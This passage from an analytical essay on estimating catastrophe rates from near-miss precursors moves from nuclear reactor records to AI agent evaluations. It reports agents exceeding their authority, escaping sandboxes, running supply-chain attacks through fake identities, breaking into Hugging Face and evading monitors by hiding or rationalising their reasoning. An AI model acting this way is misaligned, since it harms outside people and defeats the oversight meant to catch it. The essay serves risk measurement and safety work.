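The estimate fell about fourteenfold in the next study. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, gives 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979 and 1.6 in 10,000 for 1980 and 1981. He reports that analysts attributed the lower risk to more reliable systems, added protective features and fewer linked failures, but luck is another possible explanation. The two years had about a third as many reactor-years as the previous eleven, so at an unchanged rate they would have contained, on average, about one event as large as Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry or Rancho Seco. The chance of seeing none would have been more than 1 in 3.

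### Near misses as evidence

Adding scores treats a precursor as a fraction of an accident, so an event with a score of 1 in 100 adds a hundredth of an accident to the total. A Bayesian analyst instead assigns probabilities to a range of possible accident rates and updates them when a precursor occurs. In 1990, Stan Kaplan proposed treating near misses this way, as weaker evidence than an accident. In *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (1996), Johnson and Rasmuson developed a Bayesian method for estimating core damage frequency from the NRC's precursors.

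In an invented example of the calculation, a plant is either safe or dangerous, and the analyst starts with a 10% probability that it is dangerous.

| | Safe plant | Dangerous plant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the precursor in a year | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that it ends in core damage | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
| Accident rate per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The average of the two accident rates, weighted by the analyst's probabilities, is 1.9 in 10,000. The precursor then occurs and ends safely. It was 2.5 times as likely to occur at a dangerous plant, and the chance of a safe ending was 98% there and 99.5% at the other kind. The odds that the plant is dangerous therefore rise by a factor of 2.46, from 1:9 to about 1:3.7, or a probability of 21%. The estimated accident rate rises to 2.9 in 10,000.

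If the event had ended in core damage, the odds that the plant is dangerous would have risen tenfold, and the estimated rate would have been 5.7 in 10,000. In this example, a near miss is therefore weaker evidence than an accident but much stronger evidence than a year without a precursor, which lowers the probability that the plant is dangerous only from 10% to 9.7%.

The result depends on how much more often the precursor happens at dangerous plants than at safe ones. If the precursor were a power loss caused by weather, it might be equally common at both. The only evidence would then be that the event ended safely, so the estimated accident rate would fall slightly. The summed-score estimate would rise, because every precursor adds its score. Both answers can be reasonable, since the Bayesian calculation compares one plant with another, while the sum estimates an average for plants like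 those in the record.

The accuracy of a Bayesian estimate depends on the probabilities that go into it. If dangerous plants had the precursor in 1 year out of 20 and safe plants in 1 year out of 25, the same near miss would raise the probability of a dangerous plant from 10% to about 12% instead of 21%. Analysts seldom have enough data to tell these two cases apart. They also have to allow for events that tend to happen together, a problem Bier and Yi address in *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*.

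### What the record of real accidents can check

One way to check a precursor-based rate is to compare it with the number of accidents that actually happened. US commercial reactors had one severe core damage accident in a little over 400 reactor-years from 1969 to 1979, or about 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, which is within the Oak Ridge range. However, that accident supplied about half of the Oak Ridge estimate, so the two figures agree partly because both count it.

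A single accident is also a weak check on any rate. If accidents arrive at random, one accident is a plausible result when the expected number is anywhere from about 0.05 to 4.7, with a 5% chance of error at each end. The Oak Ridge estimate corresponds to roughly two accidents, so it could be too low by a factor of about 2.4 or too high by a factor of about 40. In the preface to Minarick and Kukielka's study, Cottrell similarly says that the estimate could be two to three times too low, or too high by one or two orders of magnitude.

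The fleet of about 100 US commercial reactors has run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without severe core damage. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 7 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At the lowest Oak Ridge rate of 1.7 in 1,000, we would expect seven or eight accidents over that period, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 2,000. Either the plants became safer after 1979 or the original estimate was too high, but we can't tell which from the record because the plants and their procedures changed.

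The accident-free record is even less informative about lower rates. If the 1980 and 1981 rate of 1.6 in 10,000 had continued, there would have been a 49% chance of no accidents since. With a rate ten times lower, the chance would have been 93%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower rate, which is weak grounds for choosing between the two estimates.

Accidents in other countries add some data, but they are hard to use. The Chernobyl reactor had a different design from American ones. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, three reactors suffered core damage after one tsunami, so an analyst could count that as three accidents or one.

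The space shuttle is a rare case in which an accident followed a precursor-based estimate. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) describes a 1990 study in which Paté-Cornell and a student used poorly bonded heat-resistant tiles as the precursor and put the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. A NASA contractor later counted tiles lost in flight instead. Only one had come off in the first 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more came off, it returned to about 1 in 1,000. An estimate based on so few events can be expected to be this unstable.

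In February 2003 Columbia broke up during re-entry on the shuttle programme's 113th flight, after debris damaged its heat shield. At 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of at least one such loss by then would have been about 11%. That is some evidence that the estimate was too low, but far from proof. The debris seems to have first hit the reinforced carbon on the edge of the left wing, which Paté-Cornell says she had generally not examined. An estimate based on tiles would have left much of that risk in u.

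### Rates, rankings and trends

Minogue considered the precursor programme most reliable for identifying the events that came closest to core damage, and least reliable for estimating the frequency of severe core damage, its best-known result. He reasoned that analysts observe the start of an accident path but have to calculate the rest, so the estimate for the end of the path depends most on the model. The data near the start could also be sparse. Oak Ridge had estimated the failure rate of auxiliary feedwater systems, which supply cooling water when the main supply fails, from just eight events.

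The programme's reports also moved away from average accident rates. Those for 1984, 1985 and 1986 gave none, and instead showed how many precursors fell into each range of scores.

Rankings are more robust than the accident rate to some errors. If a model makes every score five times too high, the accident rate is also five times too high, but the order of the events does not change. Errors that affect only some events can change the order. Scores can also be a poor guide to importance even when accurate. In June 1980 the reactor at Browns Ferry failed to shut down properly when operators tried to insert its control rods. The event scored only about 3 in 10,000, largely because little time had passed since the last successful shutdown, and was not listed among the dominant events. Minogue still thought it important for what it showed about the reliability of the shutdown system. Sattison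 would rank types of precursor by frequency as well as by score, since a frequent minor failure can point to a weakness that a ranking by score alone would hide.

The changes in method described earlier also make trends less reliable. There were 14 precursors with scores of 1 in 10,000 or more in 1991, 7 in 1992 and none in 1997. The 1992 analyses were the first to give plants credit for alternate equipment and procedures that licensees had recently added, and the first that licensees reviewed before publication. In 1994 the programme adopted new, more detailed models. Some of the decline was probably real, since the extra equipment made plants safer, but chance and the changes in method could also have contributed. Sattison concludes that the reports are not a proper basis for judging overall risk trends.

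A regulator deciding whether a plant is safe enough needs to know how likely an accident is, and comparing precursor rates does not show this. If the precursor rate halves and everything else stays the same, the accident rate may have fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, or from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) argues that precursor data can reduce uncertainty about the likelihood of an accident because they are much more plentiful than accident data.

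## Which events are counted in AI systems, and what is recorded

American nuclear plants report faults under common rules, and one regulator scores them against one set of thresholds. AI has no such arrangement. Developers, government testers and journalists each choose what to count, and readers often compare the results as if they measured the same thing. The events fall into four kinds:

- a harmful output, which is something a model writes or proposes that a detector labels as dangerous
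- an unauthorised action, which is a single step, such as a tool call, that the agent had no permission to take
- a partly completed plan, which is a series of steps toward a harmful result that stops at some stage
- a capability, which is a dangerous task that a model can complete when someone asks it to

These categories overlap. For example, a detector may flag an unauthorised action that is also one step in a plan. Harmful outputs, unauthorised actions and partly completed plans can all be precursors if they happen where they could lead to real harm. A capability is only a proxy, because a model that can do something dangerous has not necessarily done it.

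### Harmful outputs

The Alignment Research Center defines the rate of harmful outputs as the probability that a detector labels a model's response as catastrophic when the request is drawn from a given distribution of inputs. The rate therefore depends on who or what produces the requests, even if the model stays the same. For example, a model could have a harmful output rate of 1 in 100 on requests from a red team, which is a group that tries to make it misbehave, and 1 in a million on requests from a company's ordinary customers.

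The count also depends on the detector, whose false alarms can outnumber real events when those events are rare. Suppose 1 output in 100,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs. In 10 million outputs, it flags 90 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. People can remove the false alarms by checking every flag, but they will still miss the ten dangerous outputs that the detector didn't flag.

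### Unauthorised actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, defines cheating in its evaluations as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. According to *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026), AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it tested had attempted this at least sometimes in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

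AISI then found more serious cases in its own records. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a challenge in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, allowing internet access so that the agents could download tools and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent used several fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

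The actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models had no cases in 44 runs, which is consistent with a rate as high as 6.6%. The set-up also caused some of the behaviour, because an error in the instructions led the agent in some runs to conclude that no permitted solution existed. However, AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed.

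To count unauthorised actions, a tester has to know what the agent was authorised to do. In its account of the incident, OpenAI says AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated network, but that nobody explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Few people would say the lack of explicit instructions permitted an agent to deceive a stranger. Milder actions are harder to classify. If an agent reads a maintainer's public profile, one tester might count it as research and another as the start of an attack, so the two would get different rates from the same logs.

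The tests also differ in how hard they push the agent to break rules. According to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, the system card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model) reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. A sandbox is a sealed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial tests in which the agent could not complete the task any other way. The 1.5% is therefore an estimate of how often the model breaks a rule when obeying it means failing, and the rate could be much lower on tasks with a permitted solution.

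OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, in which GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 740. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read private messages.

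If the flags were independent, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. But the difference depends on counting only the higher severity levels, which cover behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Flags for milder behaviour were about equally common for both models, and flags for searching for credentials were more common for Astra. An analyst could truthfully report that the precursor rate had halved, stayed about the same or risen, depending on which flags they counted.

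### Partly completed plans

A single action reveals little about how far an agent would go, so AISI also built a test that records how much of a harmful plan the agent carries out. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) simulated the conditions of the July incident. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios, most beginning with a summary of failed attempts to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Other AI models simulated everything the agent could reach, so nothing it did affected a real system.

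The researchers divided the plan into five stages: investigating an outside target, developing an attack, creating a false identity, influencing a human reviewer and trying to deliver the malicious code. The first two have no effect outside the challenge. Astra reached the last stage in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, although the GPT-5.5 figure comes from fewer scenarios. The agents sometimes ran out of steps before the last stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

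Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% and 6.3% and says the model completed an attack in these runs. The last stage, however, includes attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked. Taking 29.2% as the rate of successful attacks would count those blocked attempts as failures of the barrier, and would leave no use for c, which is supposed to include that barrier.

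The rates also depend on how the instructions are worded. Souly and colleagues chose the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing, and it reached the last stage in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When they added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs (8%). A rate from this kind of test is therefore of little use without the instructions given to the model. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off throughout, and Souly and colleagues think they would have blocked much of the behaviour.

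In November AISI published results for eight models on the same evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also examined the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped in attempts that did not reach the last stage.

| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
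| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of an obstacle, such as an account it could not create, so it might go further if the obstacle were weaker or the model more skilled. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it reasoned that the attack was out of bounds. This is more reassuring, although recent Anthropic models more often suspect they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues call these reasons only indicative because many transcripts showed both.

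A log that records only the stage a run reached omits why the run stopped there. If the payment company's agent finds a password and does not use it, the company should want to know whether the agent decided against using it or the password had expired. An expired password is a barrier that happened to hold, so that run is closer to a near miss.

Agents can also skip stages. Some tried to deliver the code without first trying to influence a reviewer, so for some models the last stage was more common than the one before it.

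### Capabilities

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three things that a company could measure before it releases a model. Training compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities are a better proxy, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. Risk estimates would in theory be the best basis for a decision, but they are too unreliable. The paper therefore recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set those thresholds.

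In December 2026, AISI published results from a test of whether AI models could take over a well-defended simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, some of its Windows security features were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

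The models in this test did what AISI had told them to do, so none of the successful runs was a precursor. The result is evidence about how likely an agent is to succeed if it attempts such an attack, which is part of c when the precursor is the attempt. It is not evidence about a, the rate of attempts. For example, if the payment company ordered its agent to find and use the administrator's password in a test, and the agent succeeded 95 times in 100, the company's logs would still show that the agent had done this without orders in only 500 of 10 million runs.

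OpenAI's overview shows why the frequency of attempts and the chance that each succeeds should be kept separate. It describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. If attempts became half as common but each became twice as likely to succeed, the product of the two, a·c, would not change.

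Some public counts include AI capabilities as well as events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories and labels them as AI incidents or hazards. Its entry *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) covers both a complaint about missing mathematical citations and the model's ability to attack computer systems. The monitor's machine-written explanation gives this ability as a reason for the label. The number of entries in such a monitor depends heavily on what journalists write about, so it should not be used as a precursor rate.

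### One precursor or 700

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged messages on an unapproved board.

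About 58% of runs contained the precursor if each agent's work counts as a run, but there was only one precursor if the whole evaluation counts as one run. This choice greatly affects any estimate that assumes independent events. Suppose each of the 700 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If these chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 50%. But the agents shared information and attacked the same company, so the same defence could have stopped most of them. If they all depended on one weakness, the total chance could be little more than 1 in 1,000.

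To estimate how often such incidents happen, it is better to count this as one event than as 700, because the agents joined a common effort and most of them might never have attacked anyone without the message board. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI had run 1,000 comparable evaluations. With one incident, the 90% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200 evaluations. An analyst who treated the 700 agents as independent events would report a falsely precise margin of about 6% either way.

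The number 700 is still worth recording because it is relevant to c. Hundreds of cooperating agents can try more routes than one agent can, and are harder to shut down. The 58% is also a useful estimate of how likely an agent is to join an attack that others have started. According to the Free Press Journal, some OpenAI staff reportedly regard the episode as a one-off. One incident is too little data to tell whether they are right.

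AISI's 122 runs have a milder version of the problem. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. A confidence interval based on ten independent runs would therefore be too narrow. The NRC's counts are similarly ambiguous, because one faulty diesel generator at Susquehanna was counted as two precursors.

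### Broad and narrow events

An analyst also has to decide how early on the path to a catastrophe to count events. An early event such as "the agent exceeds its authority" is broad and includes many harmless runs, while a late event such as "the agent issues the delete command" is narrow. The table uses the payment company's logs to show the drawbacks of each choice. It again assumes that the reviewer and the backups fail together 1 time in 100, and that all losses come through the delete command.

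| Event | Runs, out of 10 million | 95% interval for a, per million runs | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds its authority | 10,000 | 980 to 1,020 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Agent also obtains the password | 500 | 46 to 55 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Agent also issues the delete command | 10 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1 in 100 |

Counting the broad event gives a precise value of a and shows change quickly. If the agent's behaviour worsened and every rate doubled, the next million runs would contain about 2,000 breaches of authority instead of 1,000, a clear increase. Delete commands would rise only from about one to about two, which could not be distinguished from chance.

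Counting every breach of authority makes c, the chance that a counted event leads to a catastrophe, too small to test. On average, one catastrophe would occur per 100,000 breaches of authority, compared with one per 100 delete commands. The company could run 100 drills in which someone issues a delete command on a copy of the system, and see how often the reviewer and the backups fail, but it could not stage 100,000 breaches and follow each one to its end. Besides the barriers, c for a breach depends on the chance that the agent finds a password and the chance that it then decides to delete the records, and both can change with the next version of the agent.

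The broad and narrow counts can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose a new version exceeds its authority in 20,000 runs, mostly by opening folders to be thorough, but issues only five delete commands, so that the broad count doubles and the narrow count halves. If an analyst keeps the old c for the broad event, the estimated risk doubles, although the real risk has probably fallen. OpenAI's flags for Astra show a similar pattern, with more searching for credentials and fewer severe violations.

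The narrow event leaves more of the risk in u. For example, an agent with the stolen password could overwrite the records instead of deleting them, and a count of delete commands would miss this.

Whichever event is counted, the company's clean record alone still allows an a·c of about 3 in 10 million. An event is useful for estimating the catastrophe rate only if the analyst has other evidence about what happens after it.

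This favours estimating the rate from the narrowest event whose c can be tested, and using broader events for early warning of change. The company should choose both before it looks at the data. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if the law lets providers decide how to quantify their own risk, and a company that counts several events before choosing among them can easily do this.

### What developers have to report

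Outside analysts can count only what developers disclose. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines four such incidents:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
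- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause covers events in which nobody is hurt, and it excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception. It would probably not have covered AISI's most serious case, because the agent deceived an outside maintainer rather than its developer. Whether it covers the Hugging Face break-in is less clear. The agents got around controls that OpenAI had set, but a developer could argue that the agents did not use deception or that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A near miss at the payment company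 would fall outside the law unless the agent had also deceived the model's developer. The developer is the one who must report, and it may never see the payment company's logs.

New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Koessler and colleagues note that these models include those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the type of incident.

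The European definition also covers less severe incidents than California's, since one death is enough and a leak of personal data might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights. But the incident must lead to one of the listed harms, so near misses are excluded. Reports under this definition will mostly describe small accidents, many of which could not have led to a catastrophe. The NRC, by contrast, receives reports of failed safety equipment even when the reactor was never in danger.

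None of these rules requires a report to state how many runs took place, which is the number an analyst needs most. A Californian report, for example, must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model.

Reports also arrive late, with delays ranging from days to months. AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions between July 25 and July 28, 2026, and AISI published its account on August 4, the same day as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and published its technical report on August 26. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access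 to the systems of three organisations during evaluations that, according to Anadolu Agency, dated back to April.

An analyst who estimated the rate of such breaches in June from public disclosures would have missed Anthropic's cases. For the same reason, the most recent months in any incident record will look safer than they were, so a falling count at the end of a series is weak evidence of improvement until late reports have had time to arrive.

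### Missed events and unknown totals

The Free Press Journal, relaying a report by Axios in September 2026, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models took actions that independent evaluators would consider problematic. Many of the incidents were not public. They came from internal tests and real-world use, and included bypassing guardrails, escaping sandboxes and trying to evade monitoring. Most are not known to have caused harm.

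Calculating a precursor rate from a number like this requires the number of runs. The newspaper notes that developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small failure rate can produce tens of thousands of incidents. With 30,000 incidents, the precursor rate a would be 10% if there were 300,000 runs, but 1 in 10,000 if there were 300 million. The report also mixes tests designed to provoke bad behaviour with ordinary use, so a single rate would not be accurate for either.

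A rising count is just as hard to interpret. The newspaper says incidents increased rapidly over a few weeks. The agents may have become worse, there may have been more runs, developers may have searched their logs harder after the Hugging Face incident, or all three.

The number of missed precursors is a separate unknown. Let d be the detection rate, the share of precursors that the analyst finds. With false alarms removed, the observed rate is a·d. If d is 50%, the payment company's ten recorded delete commands stand for twenty, and the true a is 2 in a million. If the company takes c from drills, its estimate of a·c is half the true value. The errors would cancel if it calculated c by dividing observed catastrophes by observed precursors, because the missing precursors would make a too low and c too high, but the company can't do this because it has no catastrophes to count.

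The error is larger if detection is a barrier. Suppose the reviewer sees only the delete commands that the monitor catches, and the backups, which are the only protection against the commands it misses, fail 1 time in 10. The expected number of catastrophes from the ten detected commands is 0.1, as before, but the expected number from ten undetected commands would be 1. The total of 1.1 is eleven times the company's estimate, although the monitor missed only half the commands.

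AISI's July incident shows how much detection can depend on luck. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found the other cases. If the agent had not used Tor, they might have found none. AISI has since been auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. The rate of 10 in 122 is more reliable than most in this field because AISI knew the total and searched every run.

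Detection also varies between models, which can distort comparisons. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes missed Astra's statements that its environment was simulated, because its reasoning differed from that of earlier models. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers instruct it to do certain sabotage tasks. If both models committed the same number of severe violations, and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's and 40% of Astra's, it would record half as many for Astra. The similar counts of milder flags are some evidence against a general fall in detection, but a model might hide severe violations more than mild ones.

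A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. They cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, which found that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. In such cases, d is lowest for the agents that are best at convincing themselves or the monitor that they are doing nothing wrong.

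The company can estimate d by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many the monitor finds, though planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones. It can also search the same logs by two methods and compare the results. Suppose an automated scan finds 40 violations, human readers find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The scan found 20 of the readers' 30, which suggests that it catches two-thirds of all violations. The total is therefore about 60, of which the two methods together found 50. This assumes that the methods miss events independently. If both tend to catch the obvious violations and miss the subtle ones, the true total is higher than 60, and the company cannot tell from the record how much higher.

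## Estimating the chance that a precursor ends in catastrophe

The payment company's agent exceeded its authority in 10,000 of 10 million runs, so if the logs missed none, the precursor rate a is 1 in 1,000. None of those runs ended in catastrophe, so the rule of three limits c, the chance that such a run ends in catastrophe, to about 3 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives

1/1,000 × 3/10,000 = 3/10,000,000

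This is the same bound the company had from its clean record before it counted any precursors. If n of N runs contain the precursor, a is n/N and the bound on c is 3/n, so the bound on their product is 3/N whatever n is. A more common precursor gives a tighter bound on c, but a rises by the same factor.

Splitting the runs doesn't help in a Bayesian analysis either. If every value of a and of c is treated as equally likely at the start, the average a·c comes out at about 1 in 10 million, the same as the average for P(C) without splitting the runs. A very rare precursor can make a·c look misleadingly small. With a single precursor in 10 million runs, the exact formula limits c to 95%, which seems to put a·c below 1 in 10 million. That figure is unreliable because one event is a poor basis for estimating a, which could be almost five times the observed rate.

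Counting precursors therefore improves the estimate only if the company knows something about c from another source.

### Modelling the barriers

The nuclear regulator gets c from a model of each plant, and AI researchers have begun to build similar models. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available tools, including the event trees and fault trees that nuclear analysts use. It also covers the bow-tie diagram, which has a critical event in the centre, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers on both sides. If the critical event is the precursor, c depends only on the right side. In one of the paper's examples, people lose effective control over a powerful AI agent, and the barriers on the right include a coordinated international shutdown. There are no past shutdowns of this kind from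 which to estimate how often one would fail.

The payment company can test its barriers with drills. Suppose the reviewer misses 1 in 10 bad delete commands in these drills, and the backups fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together 1 time in 100, which is the value of c assumed earlier for a delete command.

Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. To show directly that c is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 drills of the whole sequence without a failure. If the reviewer and the backups fail independently, 300 successful drills of the reviewer and 300 successful restorations of the backups would put each failure rate below about 1%, and so the product below 1 in 10,000, though with slightly less confidence.

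The assumption of independence may well be wrong. Suppose the company is short of staff on 1 day in 10. On those days the reviewer and the backups each fail 55% of the time, and on other days each fails 5% of the time. Each barrier still fails 1 time in 10 overall, so separate drills would give the same results. But the two fail together about 1 time in 31, roughly three times as often as if their failures were independent. If their failures always coincided, c would be 1 in 10.

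A Bayesian network can represent this problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. The analyst could add staffing as a cause of both failures, but would have to think of it and estimate how much it matters. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairwise links grows from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. They write that most current AI risk models assume that factors are independent and rarely justify it. The assumption is especially doubtful for AI, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

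*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian networks to model nine kinds of cyberattack by people who use AI, such as ransomware against small firms. It divides each attack into at most 14 steps and estimates the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did. (The next section discusses when such chances can be multiplied.) If the precursor is an attempted attack, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is one part of c. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to calculate the expected loss by multiplying this chance by the number of attempts and the damage per successful attack.

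Barrett and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts. Each step in their models either succeeds or fails, so an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who leaves none. The models also leave out any new defences that targets adopt in response to AI.

These models need to allow for repeated attempts. If a barrier stops 9 attempts in 10 and an agent makes 20 independent attempts in one run, it gets through in 88% of runs. Real attackers may do better because, as Touzet and colleagues note, they learn from their first hundred failures before making the next attempt. The company should therefore measure how often a barrier fails per run as well as per attempt.

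A model also omits every path that its builders did not think of. According to Jackson and colleagues, many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on risk.

### Continuing a run past the point where it stopped

The payment company could also find out what might have happened if its ten delete commands had not been stopped. It would restore copies of its systems and the agent's working memory to the moment of each command, then simulate the reviewer and let the agent continue. Repeating this many times would show how often the agent destroys the records.

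Suppose the company continues each of the ten runs 100 times and never loses the records. These 1,000 trials would limit c to about 3 in 1,000 if they were independent, but they come from only ten incidents. If 1 incident in 20 has a feature that makes disaster likely, such as backups that share the stolen password, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten has it. For delete commands in general, the upper limit on c is therefore still 26%, the same as for ten trials.

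Simulation is better evidence about what the agent would do than about whether the barriers would hold. A simulated software maintainer, like the one in AISI's supply-chain test, may refuse malicious code more or less often than a tired volunteer would. The agent may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The simulation ends when the records are gone, so the company would still have to estimate how often the loss of the records leads to more than a billion dollars in damage.

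### Records from other fields

Records can sometimes help estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. Paté-Cornell describes an airliner on which rare maintenance errors sometimes caused the leading-edge flaps and slats to drop on one side during flight. This had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical time. Her students calculated the probability of a drop during take-off, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure. If drops are equally likely at any time, the chance that one is dangerous is roughly the share of flying time spent in those conditions. The same calculation could greatly underestimate the risk from an AI agent, which might be more likely to misbehave when it can tell that its reviewer is away.

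Where there are no AI records, an analyst can borrow data from a similar process. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls such data lookalike distributions. In the paper's example, AI-driven robots take over picking goods in a warehouse. Perrier starts with the distribution of picking times for conventional machines, then adds a small probability, ε, that a time comes from a second distribution in which extreme values are much more common. Experts choose ε, and the analyst revises it as data on the AI system arrive.

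The payment company could try the same method. Suppose records of human intruders and careless administrators show that 1 in 10,000 deletions of live data costs more than a billion dollars. The analyst sets ε at 1% and assumes that 1 in 10 of these exceptional incidents costs that much. Then

c = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

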